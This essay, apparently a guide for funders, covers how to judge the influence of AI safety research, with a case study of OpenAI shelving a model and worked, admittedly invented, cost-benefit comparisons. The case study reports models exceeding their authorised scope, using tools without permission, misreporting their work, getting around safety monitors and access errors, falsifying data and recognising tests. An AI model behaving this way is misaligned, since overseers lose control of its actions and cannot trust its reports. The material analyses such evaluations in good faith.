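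A funder may care especially about research that can stay influential after a change of government. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) searched documents from congressional committees and publications from 121 think tanks for papers that both sides of US politics use. Among papers with at least two policy citations, both sides had cited 6.7 percent, compared with about 14.1 percent expected if party made no difference. In computer science, the share was only a fifth to a quarter of the expected level.

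Papers that both sides cited were older, less likely to be preprints, and more prominent among scientists. Think-tank documents that cited them later received 36.9 percent more policy citations than comparable documents. Furnas and Wang warn that these are correlations, and that the two parties may use the same paper for different purposes. The congressional documents also end with the 2019–2020 Congress, before AI chatbots became a political issue, so the computer science figure may not apply to AI safety today.

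None of these databases covers a company's private decision to train or release a model, so an evaluator has to look at the decision itself.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had become worse at staying within its authorised scope and at telling users what it had done. It sometimes continued with a task, or used outside tools, without asking permission.

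Jain described a trade-off behind these failures. OpenAI wanted the model to keep trying when a task became difficult instead of giving up, which it calls laziness. The new model was less lazy, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. But a model that tries harder to get past obstacles may also try harder to get past restrictions.

#### Which research the tests drew on

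OpenAI hasn't published the scores that led to the decision. Its *Deployment safety* page covers how deployed models perform, and recent updates include a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, but not GPT-6.1 Astra. The best available guide is the set of tests OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, several of which measured the same two kinds of failure. The table gives results for GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

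| Behaviour the test looked for | Who built the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a safety monitor's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access error | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted target outside the task | OpenAI, using ExploitGym | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsifying data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |

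OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI used similar tests on GPT-6.1, its own staff did most of the relevant research, while outsiders contributed a benchmark and some additional checks. OpenAI may have used different tests, because it had updated some of its alignment tests by 22 September.

The tests also have limits. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. In about half of its runs at the highest reasoning setting, the model mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment. A company that relies on such tests could release a dangerous model, although a bad result is still a good reason to investigate.

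#### What else could explain the decision

OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious in late September. The press had spent weeks reporting on intrusions by OpenAI's agents into outside systems. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. A US Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week.

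On 29 September, the day after the announcement, OpenAI added a section to GPT-6 Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the older model. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to avoid attention, we would expect it to slow down its other agent products too, so this fits better with a specific problem in GPT-6.1 than with a general retreat. Public pressure may still have played a part, because cancelling one well-known release could be an easy way to look careful while continuing with the rest.

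Another possible cause is OpenAI's training pause in late September. The incident that led to the pause involved a model other than GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But the pause would have left OpenAI less time to repair GPT-6.1 before the planned launch.

The decision may also have had little to do with preventing catastrophe. Customers don't want a model that misreports its own work, so a company might withdraw one for purely commercial reasons. Jain said OpenAI sets "an extremely high bar" for models it releases to users, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026). Many of the known security incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release, and cancelling a public release does nothing by itself about that danger.

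Competition gave OpenAI a reason not to cancel a flagship model. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the announcement, and OpenAI's developer conference took place the next day. That timing made the cancellation more awkward, so a serious internal reason is more likely. OpenAI's loss was limited, though, because it planned to keep the underlying base model and train it further.

#### What outsiders can verify

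Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI cancelled the release, when it announced this, and what reasons it gave. But most of the press coverage relies on Jain's interview with The Wall Street Journal, so it doesn't provide much independent support. Outsiders can't see the scores, the standard the model had to meet, or whether OpenAI set that standard before it ran the tests.

OpenAI probably has records that would settle the question. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Minutes showing that the group approved the release, saw the test results and then reversed itself would be nearly conclusive evidence that the results changed its decision. OpenAI has promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and they could ask to see any such minutes.

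The next release is a partial check on whether test results determined OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1. If they did, OpenAI should have released a new model only once it did better where GPT-6.1 had failed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the two problems that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1.

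GPT-6.1 may have been much worse. Without its scores, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met a fixed standard or OpenAI relaxed the standard. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, so similar scores don't guarantee similar behaviour in ordinary use.

Even the length of the delay is uncertain. GPT-6.2 came out 50 days after the announcement, but only 17 to 47 days after GPT-6.1 was due, depending on when in October that release was planned. If OpenAI had always intended to release GPT-6.2 in November, the decision removed one version from the schedule without delaying the next.

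The internal tests probably contributed to the decision, because OpenAI named specific failures in its own product, gave up a launch at an awkward time, and kept releasing products that used the older model. The case for crediting any particular outside programme is much weaker. An evaluator might think there is a 70 percent chance that the tests were decisive and, if they were, a 20 percent chance that OpenAI would have missed the problems without outside research. Those estimates imply a 14 percent chance that outside research was necessary.

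### Why written commitments are weak evidence

A written commitment requires little of a developer until it applies, and the developer can usually rewrite it. So it may not be more valuable than a single cancelled release, even though it also covers future releases.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company intends to manage the risks of increasingly capable models. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the company didn't have adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

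Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also thought some of the strongest safeguards were too difficult for one company to achieve alone, so it separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

The main criticism is that a promise to pause matters most when competition is close, and the new version removes it in that situation. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. A company that expects to lose customers by pausing has a strong incentive to conclude that its lead is too small.

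Which side is right depends on how rivals would respond if Anthropic paused alone, and on how much of the danger comes from Anthropic's own models.

Either way, an evaluator who had credited a research programme with the original pledge would have overestimated the programme's lasting effect. Developers can also pause without a written pledge, as Anthropic did when it suspended some of its riskier training six months after the rewrite.

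In November, OpenAI said that each model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. These reviews are promising, but the useful evidence will come from what OpenAI does when a valuable model fails one. OpenAI could help outsiders by publishing how many models fail and whether it ever grants exceptions.

An evaluator can give a commitment more weight if an outsider checks compliance, if breaking the commitment has a known penalty, and if the developer can't change it quickly. A commitment that the developer can change at any time should count only for as long as it is likely to last.

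### The limits of tracing

Better records would solve only some of these problems. So few companies build the most capable AI systems that ordinary statistics rarely help. Suppose there are six, and researchers give a finding to three of them, chosen at random. If those three change their practice and the other three don't, the probability of getting that result by chance is 1 in 20. If only two of the three change, and none of the others do, the probability is 1 in 5.

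Even this small experiment would be hard to run. Companies read each other's publications, hire each other's staff and respond to the same accidents, so the three without the finding would probably hear of it. Researchers could instead brief the companies in random order, a few weeks apart, and see whether each company's behaviour changes after its briefing. This might work for a technical method of modest importance, but it would be irresponsible to withhold a finding about an urgent danger from some companies.

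Secrecy can lead evaluators to underestimate or overestimate the influence of research. Research that persuades a company not to start a dangerous project may leave no public trace, while a company may publicly credit research for a decision it made for other reasons. Interviews with staff can help, particularly if the interviewer asks what led to the decision before naming the programme under evaluation. But staff who want a grant to continue, or who now work for the research team, have reasons to exaggerate the programme's influence.

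A decision may have several causes, each enough on its own. If bad test results, a lawsuit and a public scandal would each have led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1, removing any one of them would not have changed the decision. An evaluator using contribution analysis could still credit the tests with a part in it. But a funder's money for the tests would have changed nothing, unless the tests led OpenAI to act sooner or to fix something it would not have fixed because of the lawsuit or scandal.

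## Scoring a programme from start to finish

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two research programmes that cost the same. Without either, the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent. The numbers in this comparison are invented, and a real evaluator would replace each with an estimate and say where it came from.

### Two programmes compared

Programme A would develop a technique that makes models safer. If every developer used it and changed nothing else, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 10 to 8 percent. The table shows how much of that reduction the evaluator can credit to the programme.

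| Adjustment | Value | Reduction left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 points |
| Chance that someone else would develop the technique anyway | 60% | 0.8 points |
| Share of the risk that comes from developers who adopt it | 50% | 0.4 points |
| Offset share | 0.5 | 0.2 points |

If the offset share is 1.2 instead of 0.5, the adopters add more risk than the technique removes, and A raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.08 points.

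Programme B would demonstrate a danger that developers have so far ignored. It makes no system safer by itself, so its direct effect is zero. It has a 5 percent chance of prompting measures that lower the risk by 4 points. That could come from a 50 percent chance that decision-makers hear of the result, a 40 percent chance that they then believe it, and a 25 percent chance that they act on it. The 5 percent covers only measures that nobody would have taken otherwise, for instance after an accident. There is also a 1 percent chance of a response that raises the risk by 3 points, such as a government deciding to build a similar system before its rivals do. The expected reduction is

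0.05 × 4 − 0.01 × 3 = 0.17 points

With an offset share of 0.5, A is slightly ahead, by 0.20 points to 0.17. The programmes are equally good when

0.4 × (1 − offset share) = 0.17

which gives an offset share of 0.575. A is therefore the better choice below about 0.58, and B is better above it. If the developer has no caution to give up, A is worth more than twice as much as B. B may be better if the developer is holding back a system until someone solves the problem that A addresses.

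If the costs differed, the funder would compare the risk reduction per dollar. If A cost twice as much as B, it would have to lower the risk by at least 0.34 points to be as good value, which requires an offset share of 0.15 or less.

Programme B is also more likely to achieve nothing, with a 94 percent chance compared with 60 percent for A. Longview, a philanthropic adviser, describes itself in *Grantmaking* as "risk-neutral", and a risk-neutral funder would look only at the averages. A funder that has to show its donors regular successes would prefer A, even if B were somewhat better on average.

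### Which numbers change the ranking

The next table varies one input at a time and leaves the others as they were. The ranges are invented too.

| Input | Value used | B overtakes A | Range | Reduction over that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset share | 0.5 | Above 0.58 | 0 to 1.2 | A: 0.40 to −0.08 |
| Chance that A's technique appears anyway | 60% | Above 66% | 30% to 90% | A: 0.35 to 0.05 |
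| Effect of A's technique if everyone uses it | 2 points | Below 1.7 | 1 to 3 | A: 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Adopters' share of the risk | 50% | Below 42.5% | 25% to 75% | A: 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Chance that B prompts useful measures | 5% | Above 5.75% | 1% to 9% | B: 0.01 to 0.33 |
| Value of those measures | 4 points | Above 4.6 | 2 to 6 | B: 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Chance that B prompts a harmful response | 1% | Never | 0% to 3% | B: 0.20 to 0.11 |
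| Harm from that response | 3 points | Never | 1 to 6 | B: 0.19 to 0.14 |

Changing any one of six of the eight inputs can reverse the ranking, and a small change is enough for most of them because the programmes are so close. The other two inputs are B's chance of a harmful response and the 10 percent baseline. Reducing that chance to zero would only bring B level with A, and the baseline doesn't affect the ranking as long as a higher baseline increases the effects of both programmes in proportion.

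The offset share produces the largest swing, 0.48 points, and is the only input whose range includes a harmful result. As a rough calculation of what it would be worth to learn the true share, suppose the funder considers shares of 0, 0.5 and 1.2 equally likely. A then lowers the risk by 0.173 points on average, almost the same as B. If the funder could learn the share before choosing, it would pick A in two of the three cases and B in the other, for an average reduction of 0.257 points. The information is therefore worth about 0.08 points, nearly half as much as either programme.

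By the same calculation, it is worth about 0.05 points to learn whether B's chance of success is 1, 5 or 9 percent, and about 0.04 to learn whether A's technique has a 30, 60 or 90 percent chance of appearing anyway. The funder should therefore investigate the offset share first, unless another answer is much easier to get. For example, the funder may learn from a phone call to a company's researchers that they have nearly finished their own version of the technique.

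Some refinements matter when the programmes are this close. If the other version of A's technique would arrive six months later, A deserves some credit for the lead. If that lead is worth a sixth of the technique's full effect, A's reduction rises to 0.25 points, and B overtakes it only at an offset share of 0.66. On the other hand, developers who don't adopt the technique may speed up to keep pace with those who do. If this adds more than 0.03 points of risk, B is ahead.

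### Investigating the offset share

The funder can begin by asking whether the developer's leaders already recognise the problem. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it. They are unlikely to allow a system's release while such a problem appears unsolved, so solving it brings the release forward. The post therefore concludes that working on very legible problems has "low or even negative expected value". Leaders may release a system without solving a problem they don't understand. Solving that problem doesn't remove a reason for waiting, so the offset share should be lower.

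This argument assumes that leaders would wait. If competition would push them to release a system they knew had a 20 percent chance of failing catastrophically, the offset share could be near 0 even for a legible problem. The funder can test the assumption by asking which system the company is holding back, what it needs before releasing that system, and whether it has released others with the same problem.

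The answer can also change during the grant. If B convinces leaders that a danger is real, they may hold back a system because of it. If A's technique then removes that danger, they may release the system with other dangers they still don't recognise. B's success would then raise A's offset share. A funder supporting both kinds of work should check whether they concern the same problem and, if so, estimate their combined effect.

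### When the sign is uncertain

A funder who can't rule out an offset share above 1 doesn't have to reject A. Suppose the share is either 0.5 or 1.2. A still lowers the risk on average unless the chance that the share is 1.2 is above 71 percent. But if the same money could pay for B, an 11 percent chance that the share is 1.2 is enough to make B the better choice.

#### Paying in stages

A funder can respond by paying in stages and stopping if the evidence turns bad. Across the three equally likely shares above, finding out in time that the share is 1.2 and stopping would raise A's average benefit from 0.173 to 0.2 points. Moving the remaining money to B would add more.

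Staged payment is already common. Under Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, a first grant is typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Coefficient Giving considers renewal once there is more evidence of success. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, subject to reports on milestones (AISI's *How to apply*).

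These conditions mainly protect the funder against a team that doesn't deliver. A team could meet every milestone while a developer prepared to use the team's technique to justify a more dangerous release. If the funder is unsure whether the programme will lower or raise risk, it also needs a milestone about the developer, such as a review of the developer's release plans before the most expensive stage begins. The review also has to come before publication, because developers can still use a published technique after the funder withdraws its money.

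Other funders put speed first. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises funding that is "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". Such funding suits a project that at worst achieves nothing. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) also accepts a high risk of failure, but its *Our grantmaking process* warns that grants differ from venture capital because a bad grant can do active harm.

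#### Choosing work that survives a wrong guess

Another response is to choose work that is useful for several kinds of developer. A and B suit opposite kinds. A developer that ignores safety findings won't take extra risks because of A, but it won't act on B either. One that responds strongly to findings may offset A's benefit by taking more risks, but it may also take B seriously.

Suppose B's chance of prompting useful measures is 1 percent with an unresponsive developer and 8 percent with a responsive one. Suppose also that half the money buys half the effect.

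| Developer | All the money to A | All the money to B | Half to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety findings (offset share 0) | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.205 |
| Responds strongly (offset share 1.2) | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.105 |

If the funder knew which developer it faced, splitting the money would never be the best choice, but a split lowers the risk in both cases. If the two descriptions are equally likely, the split gives an average of 0.155 points, compared with 0.16 for A and 0.15 for B, so splitting gives only 0.005 points less than choosing A. The loss would be larger if research on half a budget achieved much less than half as much.

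A single programme can be useful with both reckless and cautious developers. A way for outsiders to measure a company's unreleased models could help regulators restrain a reckless developer and help cautious developers trust each other enough to slow down together. It would achieve little if companies refused to allow the measurements.

#### Adding a rule on use

The funder can also try to lower the offset share by pairing the technique with a rule on how developers use it. A limit on computing power would probably work better than a cap on the monthly hazard. If the share is 1.2 without a rule and 0.3 with one, A raises the risk by 0.08 points without the rule and lowers it by 0.28 points with it. A then breaks even if the rule has a 22 percent chance of taking effect, and matches B if the chance is about 69 percent.

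Funders could ask a research team to share its technique early only with developers that accept limits on its use. This gives the team little leverage if the developers expect to have their own version soon. In the example, there is a 60 percent chance that somebody will develop one, so a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse them without losing much.

### What a direct-effect score rewards

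Researchers learn what funders pay for and adjust their applications. If funders score only direct effects, B gets zero, however likely it is to change what developers do. Researchers who could produce useful demonstrations then have a reason to work on techniques instead.

Several funders put risk first in their stated criteria. The first criterion in Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) is "Impact on Reducing Existential AI Risks". The other criteria cover feasibility, fit with the programme, the team's ability and the potential for a large impact, but not how developers would respond. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences asked applicants for "a plausible argument for why this will meaningfully reduce risks" from the most capable AI systems.

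Nobody can check such an argument within a normal grant, so a team needs something else to report. Foresight gives priority to projects with "concrete milestones and deliverables" within one to three years. A benchmark fits that requirement because it produces a score on schedule, even if the score mostly follows general capability. Schmidt Sciences guards against this by warning that benchmark proposals are uncompetitive without a credible argument that the benchmark is valid. The applicant has to explain, for example, whether it measures what it is supposed to, predicts later behaviour, and still works once developers train their models to do well on it.

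A direct-effect score can also favour work that companies would do anyway. Suppose one technique would lower the risk by 2 points but has a 60 percent chance of appearing without the grant, while another would lower it by 1 point and has a 10 percent chance. On direct effect alone, the first scores twice as high. After adjusting for the chance that each would appear anyway, the first is worth 0.8 points and the second 0.9. The researchers may still prefer the first, since a company that wants the technique is more likely to help with it and adopt it.

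The industry-backed AI Safety Fund may face this problem. It plans to spend its remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Urgency is a sensible reason to fund research, but if a bottleneck is urgent for the companies, they have a strong reason to remove it themselves, and removing it may let them release systems sooner.

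Reviewers' knowledge creates a further bias. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, listed 21 areas of technical research it wanted to fund. Its *Request for Proposals* acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". The evaluators' judgments are better informed in those areas, but the bias also gives researchers a reason to stay within them.

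### What an influence score rewards

Some funders also look for effects on behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute asked applicants to the Alignment Project to show that their work was "actionable" and to consider how it "aligns with industry or regulatory needs". In its governance call, Coefficient Giving favoured research whose plausible results would have "concrete implications for strategy or policy".

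These are reasonable requests, but a funder that counts influence without judging whether it reduces risk will make mistakes. It would credit B with a 6 percent chance of success, because it would count both the response that removes 4 points of risk and the one that adds 3.

An influence score rewards alarming results because they attract attention. Suppose ten teams test a safe model, and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. There is a 40 percent chance that at least one team will report a false alarm. If journals, journalists and funders notice only alarming results, the public won't see the reassuring ones.

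Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warned of a similar problem in research on whether AI systems scheme. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers were too quick to see human traits in the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the paper also noted that most papers claiming to find scheming came from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. This doesn't show that the findings are wrong. Summerfield and most of his co-authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute. Their paper also proposed ways to make the research more rigorous.

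Pressure inside companies can favour reassuring findings. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its drawbacks. The article also describes policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications, which discouraged researchers from starting projects they might not be able to publish. These anonymous accounts of one company are weak evidence about how common the practice is, but they suggest that evaluators should not take a shortage of worrying papers from a company as a sign that it found nothing to worry about.

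Influence also depends on access to companies' models. Open Philanthropy warned that outside evaluators already faced "significant access constraints" and that tighter security would make these worse. A team that needs a company's permission to test its models has a reason to avoid embarrassing that company. In *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), the AI Safety Fund promised that views critical of its funders would not rule out a grant. However, it required projects to focus on the most capable models, and a company can still restrict access to those after the fund has paid.

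Funders may be too close to researchers as well. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, describes a small community in which funders, researchers and company staff are often friends, former colleagues or partners. Its sources generally thought people handled these ties in good faith. Even so, a well-connected team can collect evidence of influence more easily, because it is already in contact with the people it needs to influence.

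### Writing the estimates down

A single score hides many of these problems. At ARM Fund, a principal investigator scores each application from −5 to +5, and other fund managers may add their own scores. The fund approves a grant if the average exceeds a threshold, likely between 2.5 and 3. The scale includes negative scores because the fund takes harm seriously. It watches in particular for work that could speed up AI progress or make dangerous AI seem safe, "potentially leading to complacency on AI risk". This is one of the clearest published criteria on behavioural effects.

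But the average can hide disagreement about whether a score should be positive or negative. Suppose two managers expect an offset share near 0 and each give a project +5, while a third expects 1.2 and gives it −2. The average is 2.67, which may be enough for approval. If each manager also wrote down their expected offset share, the fund could see what they disagreed about and investigate it.

Funders have often skipped explicit estimates. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a fund manager guessed that colleagues made rough calculations for 5 to 20 percent of grants. They also used other methods, and often didn't need a new calculation because applications were similar. The fund is now closing, but some of its managers will continue at ARM Fund, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

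A calculation like the one for A and B takes an hour or two once the evaluator has the inputs, so it is practical for a large grant. Coefficient Giving already asks applicants for governance grants to identify "significant potential failure modes and downside risks". It could also ask for the developer's most likely response and its probability.

Applicants may try to game any published measure. A funder that counts meetings with officials, for example, will encourage pointless meetings. It can reduce the problem by also judging what the meetings achieved and letting reviewers overrule a score if they explain why in writing. To avoid rewarding only alarming results, it can approve a test before anyone knows the outcome and require the team to publish whatever it finds. Schmidt Sciences takes a step in this direction by expecting applicants to state what the field would learn if their project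 failed.

Within a few years, the funder can usually check some of the applicant's and reviewers' estimates by seeing whether another team developed a similar technique and which companies adopted it. The offset share may never become clear, because nobody can observe what the same developer would have released without the research.
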